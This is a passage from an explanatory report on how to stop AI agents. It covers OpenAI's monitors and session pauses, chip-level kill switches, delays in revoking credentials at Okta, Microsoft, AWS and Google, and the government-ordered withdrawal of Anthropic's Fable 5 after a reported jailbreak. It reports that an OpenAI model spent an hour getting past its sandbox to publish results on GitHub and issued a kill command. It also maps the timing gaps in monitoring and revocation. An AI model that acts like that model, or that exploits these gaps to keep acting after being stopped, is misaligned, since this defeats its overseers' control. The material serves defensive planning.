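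Even this total excludes detection time. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system surfaces concerning activity. If an alert takes that long, the total rises to an hour and 35 seconds, of which the stop itself is less than 1%. There is no limit on how long the system can take to detect a problem in the first place. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs.

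In September the shutdown took about five times as long as the rule would have allowed. The rule covered training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it required an alert of the highest priority. NDTV gives neither the model's name nor the alert's priority, so it is uncertain whether the rule applied. If it did, staff should have paused the run after half an hour because they were confused about whether to stop it. If it didn't, either OpenAI was not treating an escape from a sandbox's internet restrictions as a top-priority matter, or the rule did not cover the training of a model capable of such an escape.

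The rule also depends on people to follow it. In its August post, OpenAI makes the teams responsible for the pause and does not mention a timer that would start it automatically if nobody responded. Control Room makes such a timer easy to build. The monitor could send a stop order at the thirtieth minute unless a named person had cleared the alert.

Even that is slow for the most dangerous behaviour. If the monitor stops the job itself, the half-hour is eliminated and only the 35 seconds after detection remain. The monitor will also stop some harmless jobs, so it matters how disruptive a mistaken stop is.

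### Pausing a session

OpenAI had already tried a simpler kind of stop in July, when it withdrew access to the long-running model that issued the kill command. The model had caused other trouble during limited use inside the company. In one case it was told to post results only to the workplace chat service Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox's restrictions and then published the results on the public code site GitHub. It sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI also built a monitor that examines the whole course of a session.

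This monitor can pause a session and alert the user who started it. The user then inspects what the model has done and can let it continue if the alarm was false. The pause resembles the category 2 stop in the machine-safety standard.

Because a mistaken pause does little damage, the monitor can act on weaker evidence. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, H the harm a stop would prevent and C the cost of stopping a harmless session. Stopping is worth it on average when

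p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose the harm would be equivalent to 100 hours of work. If a mistaken pause delays the user by six minutes, or 0.1 hours, the monitor should pause the session whenever the probability of harm is above about 0.1%. If a mistaken termination destroys 25 hours of work, the threshold for terminating is 20%. A company that can only terminate sessions will have to wait for stronger evidence.

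The weakness of this pause is that the user decides when to lift it. The user knows the task and may quickly see that an odd command was harmless. But the user also wants the task finished, and someone who has dismissed five false alarms will readily dismiss the sixth. The user can reasonably decide whether to resume a model that has opened the wrong file, but if a model appears to be breaking out of its sandbox, someone with no stake in the result should decide.

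To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged those they missed, including the kill command, to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no percentages, and it acknowledged that a replay does not always reproduce the original misbehaviour, because the model's choices vary and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. The company then restored limited access, and after several weeks it reported no serious circumvention. It was still adjusting the monitor to reduce needless interruptions, which users had evidently experienced.

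### Off-switches in the chips

Both the session pause and Control Room are software. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 that software controls are not enough. In a conference speech reported in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, he said that most safety work assumes that the hardware is secure and that operators can pull the plug on it. He wanted to make sure that they can, with kill switches built into AI clusters, sensors that detect abnormal behaviour, and protected ways of running code inside the processors.

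A switch in the chip would matter most if an intruder or a model had altered the software on the machine, because an altered inference engine could ignore a refusal from Control Room. One possible design is a chip that works only while it holds a current permission signed with the operator's secret key. The chip would check the signature in its own circuits and stop working when the permission expired, so the operator could halt it by not renewing the permission.

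This design has the same trade-off as Control Room's cache. A permission that lasts an hour leaves the chip running for up to an hour after the operator decides to stop it, but shortening the permission to a second makes every chip depend on an unbroken connection. A chip-level switch is also far less selective. One processor may serve many jobs and one job may use many processors, so stopping a single agent this way would halt a lot of unrelated work. The switch suits an emergency in which the operator has lost control of the machines themselves.

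The idea was at an early stage when Ho spoke. TechRadar reports no product, test result or delivery date, and Ho said that the field lacked good benchmarks for hardware designed around agents. New circuits would not help with chips already in data centres. Stopping an agent on those chips at the hardware level means cutting the power, which also ends every other job on the machine.

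## Revoking credentials: Okta's procedure and the life of a token

A firm can stop an agent's outside actions without finding the computer it runs on, as long as the services it uses stop accepting its credentials. Many firms issue credentials through an identity provider, a company whose software keeps the list of a firm's accounts and verifies them for other services. Okta is one of the best known. In March, Okta (2026) announced a product for managing AI agents and promised a kill switch that could "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strayed from its task, but the procedure in Okta's support pages is slower and does less.

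### Three things to disable

Suppose the firm has registered its purchasing agent with Okta, and at two o'clock an administrator notices it ordering the same paper repeatedly. According to Okta's support article on the kill switch, she has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server, which issues its tokens. She has to do this by hand because policy violations and odd behaviour don't trigger the kill switch. When Okta wrote the article, it planned to add automatic triggers but had not yet released them. In the meantime, it told customers who needed a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for staff.

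Disabling the agent's record is not enough on its own because, according to Okta's guide to agent statuses, it does not affect the agent's credentials or linked applications. Deleting the record removes the agent from Okta but not from the provider's own platform. Okta lets an administrator deactivate a public key only when the agent has at least two, so she cannot deactivate an agent's only key. Disabling the authorization server is the broadest step, because it also prevents any other agents that get their tokens from that server from renewing them.

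After all three steps, the agent cannot obtain new tokens, but any token it already holds keeps working until it expires, unless the administrator also revokes it. If the harness received a one-hour token at 1:55 and she finishes at 2:05, it can keep ordering paper until 2:55. Okta's product datasheet is consistent with this, as it describes manual deactivation as preventing new token requests and future authorizations. Okta's promise to revoke every token appeared under a separate heading, "Universal Logout for AI Agents", in an announcement where the company warned that features not yet available might arrive late or never.

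The administrator therefore needs a fourth step, revoking the existing tokens. Whether this has any effect depends on how the supplier's ordering service checks tokens.

### Access tokens, refresh tokens and API keys

Most of these tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets software act on an account without knowing its password. The harness attaches an access token to every request it sends to a service. Access tokens usually expire within hours, and the harness then sends a refresh token to the authorization server to get a new access token. Refresh tokens last longer, and the harness never sends them to the ordering service. An API key is a simpler credential, a fixed secret that typically works until somebody deletes it.

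Revoking only the access token achieves very little, because the harness can use its refresh token to get a new access token almost at once. If the administrator revokes only the refresh token, the current access token may keep working until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, requires authorization servers to be able to revoke refresh tokens and recommends that they be able to revoke access tokens too. When a server that supports both revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate every access token based on the same grant of permission. When it revokes an access token, it may also revoke the refresh token but is not required to.

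The standard is poorly suited to stopping a misbehaving agent, though. Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote it for software that gives up its own tokens, for example when a user logs out, and the server accepts a revocation request only from the client to which it issued the token. In the purchasing agent, that client is the harness. They also say that the standard is not meant in general as a countermeasure against token theft and abuse. An administrator has to use whatever controls her identity provider offers instead. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft from an Okta employee, proposes a standard request that a security tool or an outside identity provider could send to have an authorization server revoke all of a user's tokens at once.

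A success message is also weak evidence that a token has been revoked. Under RFC 7009, the server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one, so an administrator who pastes in the wrong string will still see a success message.

### Why a revoked token still works

Many access tokens carry everything a service needs to know. The authorization server writes the account, its permissions and an expiry time into the token, then signs the whole text with a secret key. The ordering service checks the signature with the matching public key, compares the expiry time with its clock, and accepts the request. Because the service does not contact the authorization server, the check is fast and keeps working if that server goes down.

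It also means revocation has no effect on the check. Revoking a token changes a record at the authorization server, but not the token's text, signature or expiry time. In *Revoke an user access token*, a thread on Okta's developer forum, a programmer describes clearing a user's sessions with the option to revoke the tokens too. Okta's server reported success, but the access token still worked. The reply explains that a service that validates tokens locally cannot detect a revocation.

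If the administrator revokes a 60-minute token at a random moment, the time it has left is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. The average is 30 minutes, enough for 600 actions by an agent that takes 20 a minute. The worst case is 60 minutes and 1,200 actions. An agent with several tokens keeps some access for longer on average. If it holds three for different services, issued at unrelated times, the last expires after an average of 45 minutes (60 × 3/4).

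Shorter lifetimes reduce these figures in proportion. A five-minute token leaves time for 50 actions on average and 100 at most, but the harness has to renew it twelve times an hour, and a brief outage at the authorization server halts every agent whose token expires during it. Microsoft experimented with shorter lifetimes for its own access tokens and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. Even a short lifetime may give a fast agent time for many actions. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) summarises an essay by Michał Piszczek with the example of a system that accepts 100 actions a second, which allows 90,000 actions in the life of a 15-minute token.

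### Looking up the token's status

The ordering service can instead check with the authorization server that each token it receives is still active. OAuth standardizes this check, called introspection, in RFC 7662. Some access tokens are only reference numbers, with the permissions stored at the authorization server, so the service has to look them up. In either case, revocation takes effect at the next lookup.

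A service has to be set up to do this. Kong's support article *OpenID Connect plugin continuing to process revoked tokens* covers gateways (software that screens requests before they reach a service) that keep accepting tokens after revocation. Kong tells customers to turn on introspection for signed tokens and turn off the cache of earlier answers, which adds a network call to every request. A 30-second cache would avoid some of those calls, but a revoked token could then work for up to 30 seconds more, or 10 actions. OpenAI made much the same compromise with Control Room, where cached permissions account for the 35-second limit.

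Microsoft considers the overhead of the extra calls too high. Its identity service, Entra ID, has no introspection endpoint, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which reports tests by the security company ERNW. After an administrator disables an account in Entra ID and revokes its refresh tokens, an ordinary access token may keep working for up to 90 minutes, long enough for an agent to take 1,800 actions.

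### Sending word of a revocation

In Microsoft's alternative, continuous access evaluation, Entra ID notifies the service when something important happens to an account, such as an administrator disabling it, resetting its password or revoking its refresh tokens. The service can therefore keep checking tokens locally instead of querying Entra ID on every request. The next time the harness presents its token after such a notice, the service refuses the request and sends the harness back to Entra ID, which requires a new sign-in.

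The method uses an open standard, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which defines how organisations send each other security events of this kind. In principle, a firm's identity provider could notify a supplier that an agent's access had ended. Lane reports that Germany has chosen the framework in its blueprint for an infrastructure shared by its sixteen states, but that the choice will be reviewed later because the software that implements the framework is still immature.

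Microsoft says the notices should take effect in near real time but may take up to 15 minutes to spread. ERNW measured the delay for four services by sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint Online and Teams mostly cut access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online, which handles email, often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator explicitly revoked the tokens. A network location rule took effect immediately every time, because the service enforces it itself. ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so its figures are rough estimates of the delay, not guaranteed limits.

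The limited coverage of continuous access evaluation is a bigger problem than its speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own resources, and only 33 of those resources supported it. Even for those 33, the software requesting a token has to ask for a revocable one, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly don't. An agent that writes its own scripts could easily end up with ordinary tokens too. Outside companies cannot connect their services to the system directly because it has no public interface for them, so a notice from Entra ID would not reach the paper supplier.

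Continuous access evaluation protects programs less than it protects people. Microsoft calls a program's account a "workload identity". According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to its cloud data, and excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft's cloud manages for the customer. The notices are sent when an identity is disabled, deleted or found to be at high risk.

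Microsoft lets these tokens last much longer because it expects notices, rather than expiry, to end access. A person's token can last 28 hours, and Microsoft gives 24 hours as the lifetime of a program's. ERNW found the longer lifetime at only 7 of the 33 resources. Notices normally stop an agent faster, but if none arrives where the longer lifetime applies, the agent has time for 33,600 actions in 28 hours, compared with 1,200 with an ordinary one-hour token. Administrators can undo the extension by setting a sign-in frequency, which brings the lifetime back to between 60 and 90 minutes.

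An administrator can remove an account from a group to take away one set of permissions, but some services may take up to a day to act on the change. In urgent cases, Microsoft advises revoking the account's sessions as well. If an administrator disables an account by mistake and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to accept it, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

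### How AWS cuts off temporary credentials

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company, lets people and programs "assume a role", which gives them temporary credentials with a set of permissions. The credentials last an hour by default and up to 12 hours if an administrator allows it. Once issued, they cannot be revoked, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS checks their permissions every time they are used, so an administrator can remove all their permissions, even though the credentials remain valid.

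The console's "Revoke active sessions" button does this by attaching a policy to the role that denies every action to anyone who assumed the role before a cut-off time, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds into the future to catch sessions that begin while the policy is still spreading through its systems. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect, and in three minutes the agent would take 60 more actions.

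Anyone who assumes the role after the button's cut-off time still gets a working session, so a harness that reacts to a refusal by signing in again could be back at work within minutes. Okta's three steps have the opposite weakness, since they prevent new tokens but don't revoke existing ones. An AWS administrator can block both old and new sessions with a policy that denies everything regardless of when the session began. She may also need to add a denial to individual resources, such as a storage folder with its own list of permitted users.

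Disabling the agent at the firm's identity provider does not affect sessions already open at AWS. In an example on AWS's security blog, an employee assumes a 12-hour role at 8 a.m. and his employer deletes his account at the identity provider at 9, but he keeps his access until 8 p.m. At 20 actions a minute, an agent with the same session could take 13,200 actions in those eleven hours.

API keys have no expiry time, so how soon a deleted key stops working depends on how quickly the deletion spreads. The security company Aikido found that after someone deletes a Google API key, some of Google's servers reject it within seconds while others go on accepting it. The longest delay was 23 minutes and the median over ten trials was about 16, as reported in Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*. During that time, Google's console doesn't show the key or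 indicate that it still works. Google at first declined to change this, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a highest-priority bug.

| What has to happen before access ends | Time | Actions at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| A 60-minute token, checked locally, expires | 30 min on average, 60 at most | 600, 1,200 |
| A cached introspection result expires | 30 s at most | 10 |
| A notice reaches SharePoint or Teams (measured) | Mostly 10–40 s | 3–13 |
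| A notice reaches Exchange (measured) | Up to 5 min | 100 |
| A notice reaches any covered service (Microsoft's limit) | Up to 15 min | 300 |
| An AWS denial policy takes effect | "A few minutes", here 3 | 60 |
| All Google servers reject a deleted API key (measured) | 16 min median, 23 longest | 320, 460 |

The figures in the last column are based on every action succeeding until access is fully cut off. After a Google key is deleted, some requests would fail before then, so the true number would be lower.

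### Measuring when revocation is complete

Piszczek, whose essay Lane summarises, proposes measuring the "revocation completion time", which runs from the decision to revoke a credential until the last route covered by the policy rejects it. Even if a server answers a revocation request in 80 milliseconds, the completion time may be an hour. He also insists on listing the routes included, because a revocation that reaches 99% of them has failed if the missing 1% is the payment service.

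A firm can run his test in an afternoon. Staff issue a credential, use it through every service and region, revoke it, and keep sending requests until each one fails. Then they check the refresh token, open connections and anything the session created, and repeat the test with a lost notice or a server restarting halfway through. They record the delay on the slowest route, because a runaway agent or an intruder needs only one route that still works. ERNW and Aikido used essentially this method on Microsoft and Google, and found delays that neither company's console displays.

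### Shared, borrowed and copied credentials

All of this assumes that the administrator knows which credential to revoke and that only one agent uses it, and often neither is true. Okta's announcement cites research in which only 22% of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own. In the rest, agents presumably work under a shared program account or a person's login.

When several agents share a credential, revoking it stops them all. The AWS button for revoking sessions affects everyone using the role, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. AWS can deny a single session without affecting the others, but only if each session was set up in advance with a distinguishing name.

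Revoking an agent's access is a harder decision when the agent uses a person's account, because doing so also locks out the person. An administrator may hesitate to lock out a buyer who may be in the middle of a delivery problem, and an agent taking 20 actions a minute will take 200 more during ten minutes of hesitation. Giving agents their own identities avoids this. Microsoft cautions that banning such identities can push teams to build agents on generic program accounts, which are harder to recognise as agents.

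An agent that can read its own configuration can copy an API key into a script, a log or a message to another agent. Revoking the key disables every copy, so revocation works better here than killing the process. But operators need to know which keys were copied, because any key they miss will still work.

Some systems make copied tokens useless by tying each token to a secret key in the client's software and requiring fresh proof, with every request, that the sender holds the key. Lane had recommended this protection, but accepts Piszczek's point that it fails against hostile code inside the client, because that code can have the client produce the proof. It also fails against an agent that has gone wrong, because the agent's harness legitimately holds the key and every proof it sends is genuine.

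### Rights passed on to sub-agents

An agent can also give some of its access to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent lets a price-comparison agent read the firm's supplier contracts, and the price-comparison agent passes the same right to a translation agent. Revoking the purchasing agent's token may not end the other two agents' access, because each may have its own token.

AEGIS (2026), a draft specification from a small initiative, requires revocation to cascade. When an agent loses a right, every agent that received the right from it, directly or through other agents, loses it too. Rights that came from elsewhere stay in place. In the example, the price-comparison and translation agents would both lose access to the contracts, but the price-comparison agent could still search a catalogue that an administrator had opened to it separately. The draft's kill switch can target one agent,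 one session, or everything acting on behalf of one person. It must take effect everywhere within 60 seconds. In that time, each of the three agents in the example could take up to 20 actions, for a total of 60.

The draft also requires a gateway to check each action just before carrying it out, so revocation also stops actions that were submitted but not yet executed. The draft forbids any use of a revoked right from the moment of revocation, yet it allows a minute for the revocation to reach every gateway and notes that a slow gateway might let an action through in the meantime. Enforcing the ban strictly would require every gateway to check a single up-to-date record before each action, the kind of extra call that Microsoft considers too much overhead.

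A cascade works only if there is a record of who gave which credential to whom. Ordinary OAuth revocation covers the tokens issued under one grant, so it misses a new API key that the agent created for itself. AWS offers a partial solution. When someone uses one role to assume another, the session name can change, and a denial aimed at the old name then misses the second session. An administrator can require a source identity, a separate label that stays the same from role to role, so that a single denial covers the whole chain within AWS. Chains that cross organisations are harder, and AEGIS defers them to a later version.

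### A narrow cut or a broad one

In August 2026, GitHub began letting administrators revoke a single type of credential, for one user or across a whole enterprise, according to its *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type*. Its emergency controls had previously acted on all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can now, for example, delete a user's personal access tokens (long strings that scripts use in place of a password) without removing the SSH keys that the person's computer uses to send code.

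Revoking only one type of credential works when the firm knows what has leaked. If an agent has posted a personal access token in a public log, deleting tokens of that type makes the leaked one useless while other automated work continues. But if the agent itself is misbehaving and also has an SSH key, it can still use that key to change the firm's code.

An administrator who isn't sure which credentials the agent holds can compare the likely losses from revoking everything with those from revoking only the known credentials. Suppose that revoking everything would lose the firm 40 hours of staff time, that a missed credential would do damage equivalent to 400 hours, and that revoking only the known credentials would lose nothing. Revoking everything is then better whenever the chance of a missed credential exceeds 40 ÷ 400, or 10%. The chance is usually higher than that early in an incident,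 because nobody has read the logs yet, and it falls as the investigation proceeds. It therefore often makes sense to revoke broadly at first and restore the credentials that prove to be safe. An accurate inventory of each agent's credentials lowers the chance from the start, so revoking only the known ones becomes reasonable much sooner.

### What keeps running

Revocation stops an action only when some service checks a credential first. The agent's process keeps running and can still act on its own machine, including by reading, encrypting or deleting local files. The two scripts that Ash left running in the Agents of Chaos study needed no account. The agent can also still reach public websites. A purchasing agent with no valid token could use the contact form on the supplier's site to ask for forty boxes of paper.

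The model will usually keep responding too, unless the administrator also revokes the key the harness uses to call it. Revoking that key effectively halts this agent's execution, provided it has no access to another model.

Some access also continues after the credential used to gain it is revoked. A service may check a token only when a connection opens. Microsoft notes that someone editing a shared document with others may keep access until they close it. An agent may also have created a link that lets anyone who has it download a file, or scheduled an export that runs tonight under the service's own authority. Piszczek counts cancelling such work as part of revocation, and the administrator has to look for it service by service. She will need working credentials to do this, so before revoking credentials broadly, she should make sure her own aren't included.

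## Disabling the model service: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Revoking one harness's key to a model halts one agent, but the company that runs the model can withdraw it from every agent at once. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 to comply with a US government order, three days after releasing them. The newsletter The Agentic Engineer (2026) called the withdrawal the first recall of a frontier model by government order.

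Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available on 9 June with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for potentially harmful requests. When the classifiers detected one, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, put this at under 5% of sessions.

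### Nine hours on a Friday

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through AWS, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day, mostly from unnamed sources. Officials spent hours that morning trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. They then set a deadline by telephone, and the Commerce Department followed with a formal letter.

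| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a suspension notice on its status page |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

A source at Anthropic told Axios about the 90-minute deadline and said that the caller gave no details of the threat. Some later accounts, such as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the deadline to the written order rather than the call. The two notice times come from IsDown's copies of the status pages, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), which are assumed to use universal time.

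Users therefore still had access to Fable 5 for about 4 hours and 40 minutes after the letter arrived. An agent taking 20 actions a minute could take 5,600 actions in that time. Much of the delay probably came from human decision-making, since the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were still discussing the order by telephone that evening.

Anthropic also does not control every service that offers its models. AWS had to cut access on its own platform, and GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across its coding assistant, Copilot. Netlify, whose gateway passes developers' requests to model providers, posted at 4:25 the next morning that requests for Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June, although the model was still offline worldwide.

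### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter's main clause, quoted in thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3*, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or providing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter did not mention American users. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, "foreign person" covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as companies incorporated elsewhere. The term included some of Anthropic's own staff.

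Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An account typically has an email address and a payment method, and a network address suggests a location, but none of these establishes citizenship. Business customers are even harder to check, because the provider sees one company's key and hundreds of employees may be using it. An agent has no nationality, so for the purchasing agent Anthropic would have had to know who wrote the emails or who read the output, depending on how a lawyer interpreted the order.

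A rough nationality check would not have been enough. If a service had ten million foreign users and its check correctly identified 99% of them, it would still admit 100,000 people whom the order excluded. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, the letter also threatened criminal charges. That threat gave Anthropic a strong reason to block too many users rather than too few.

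Officials may have wanted the model withdrawn for everyone. Thezvi cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amodei told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out," and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." An analysis published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP suggests that the order applied to foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. These accounts can both be true. If the government wanted the model gone but had the power to restrict only foreigners' access, the order still led to a full withdrawal because Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users.

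An operator can disable a service for particular users or agents only if it can tell them apart from the others. The shutdowns in June and July included narrow ones as well as the broad one, and each depended on something the operator could recognise.

| Boundary of the stop | What the operator has to recognise | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The model's name in each request | Other Claude models stayed available |
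| One group of organisations | The customer's account | Mythos 5 returned to approved organisations first |
| One kind of request | The content of the request | A classifier does this, with errors |
| Foreign nationals | The citizenship of everyone behind a request | Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone |

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but was restored first. A likely reason is that Anthropic and the government knew exactly who its users were. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, so no organisation had to separate its staff by nationality.

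Customers can also disable a model for their own users. Fable 5 was off by default for companies using Copilot, and an administrator had to enable it, so any company could also withdraw it from its staff. Finer control requires better records of who and what is using a service. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, now tells companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A provider that checked every user's passport could have obeyed the June order precisely, but it would also hold identity documents for hundreds of millions of people.

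### The case for the order and against it

The letter gave no details of the security concern, so the government's case is known mainly from officials' remarks to reporters. One official told Axios that no other company's model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level should go through the administration until national security agencies had strengthened their defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access. Nolan (2026) also reports fears of unauthorised Chinese access, although thezvi, citing *The Verge*, attributes these fears to confusion with an incident some weeks earlier.

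The government's worry has some merit because the two models share the same core. Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5, and a small breach may be a step towards a large one.

Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that this breach was narrow. It said the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. It later tested the single case in which Fable 5 had produced code to exploit a flaw, and every model it tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models on this basis would halt new releases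 across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on whether the reported technique was dangerous. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. However, Anthropic had given her the report, and most of the other evidence comes from Anthropic's own testing. The government disclosed no findings that could be compared with Anthropic's.

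Thezvi calls the government's reasoning nonsense but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. A pause on Friday afternoon while Anthropic investigated might have left customers without the model for a weekend. It might also have lasted as long as the actual withdrawal, since officials had offered no test that the model could pass to return.

The legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department's export bureau issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user who receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code. Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless considered the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls a week later. S&P Global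 (2026) reports that the head of the bureau afterwards told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

### What it took to restart

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that some government agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to approve it. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic restored its own platforms first and promised to re-enable the cloud companies' versions as quickly as possible.

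The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

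Attempts with the same technique are not really independent. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5's prompts and outputs for 30 days to detect abuse, so a persistent attacker risks discovery. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

The classifier disables the service only narrowly, by sending one kind of request to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The drawback is that it more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign, so that dangerous ones are still blocked when a classifier makes a small error.

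Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic does not say which of these promises, if any, the government required. Perez describes the models' return as a structured reopening that depended on evidence, which existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. But nobody had agreed on the conditions beforehand.

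Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June technique would score low on the first measure. The scale would help in a future dispute only if the officials who can order a stop also accept it and agree on the score at which a model should go offline.

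### An agent without its model

Suppose the purchasing agent was halfway through an order when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Its harness sends a request for the next step and receives an error. The harness, the firm's credential and the mail trigger still work. What happens next depends on how the firm's developers wrote the harness, and on any gateway between the harness and the model.

The withdrawal stopped some agents and changed the model behind others. *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, from LLM Gateway, which serves models from several providers, reports that a harness requesting Fable 5 by name received HTTP error 410 ("Gone"), while the gateway's automatic routing skipped the model. On Anthropic's own service, according to Claude Marketplaces, new sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, but direct software calls failed.

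A harness that simply fails is the easiest to reason about, if it saves its progress. Axios reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task. With the purchasing agent, this could leave an order half-finished.

Waiting can lead to duplicate orders later. If the mailbox receives 30 requests a day and the harness holds them all, 570 will be waiting when the model returns after 19 days. Staff will have bought most of the paper themselves by then, and the agent will order it again unless somebody clears the queue.

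Retrying makes sense when a fault is short. On 16 July, some Copilot requests to Fable 5 failed over a period of about four and a half hours, with an average error rate of 1.4%, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026). A second attempt would usually have worked. During the June withdrawal, a harness that retried once a second would have sent about 1.6 million requests without success.

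Switching to another model keeps the agent working, which most customers want from a fallback but which can also prevent a stop from working. If the firm's agent is misbehaving because of a hostile email or a bad note in its memory file, the substitute model will read the same text and may make the same mistake. It may also make new ones, because it may respond differently to instructions that the firm tested only on Fable 5, and its safeguards may be weaker.

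A fallback can also stay in place after the original model is restored. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, from the software company Cosmic, warned customers that agents the company had rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay on that model until someone switched them back. An operator who assumes the restored model is running could spend weeks reading test results from the wrong model.

A firm can prepare by having the harness treat a withdrawal differently from an outage. After a temporary error, the harness might retry for a few minutes. After a 410, it could begin a category 1 stop and pause the mail trigger until a person chooses a model from a tested list. Anyone who wants to stop an agent by removing its model has to block every model on that list, perhaps at three companies. Even then, any scripts the agent already scheduled will keep running.

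### Customers look for substitutes

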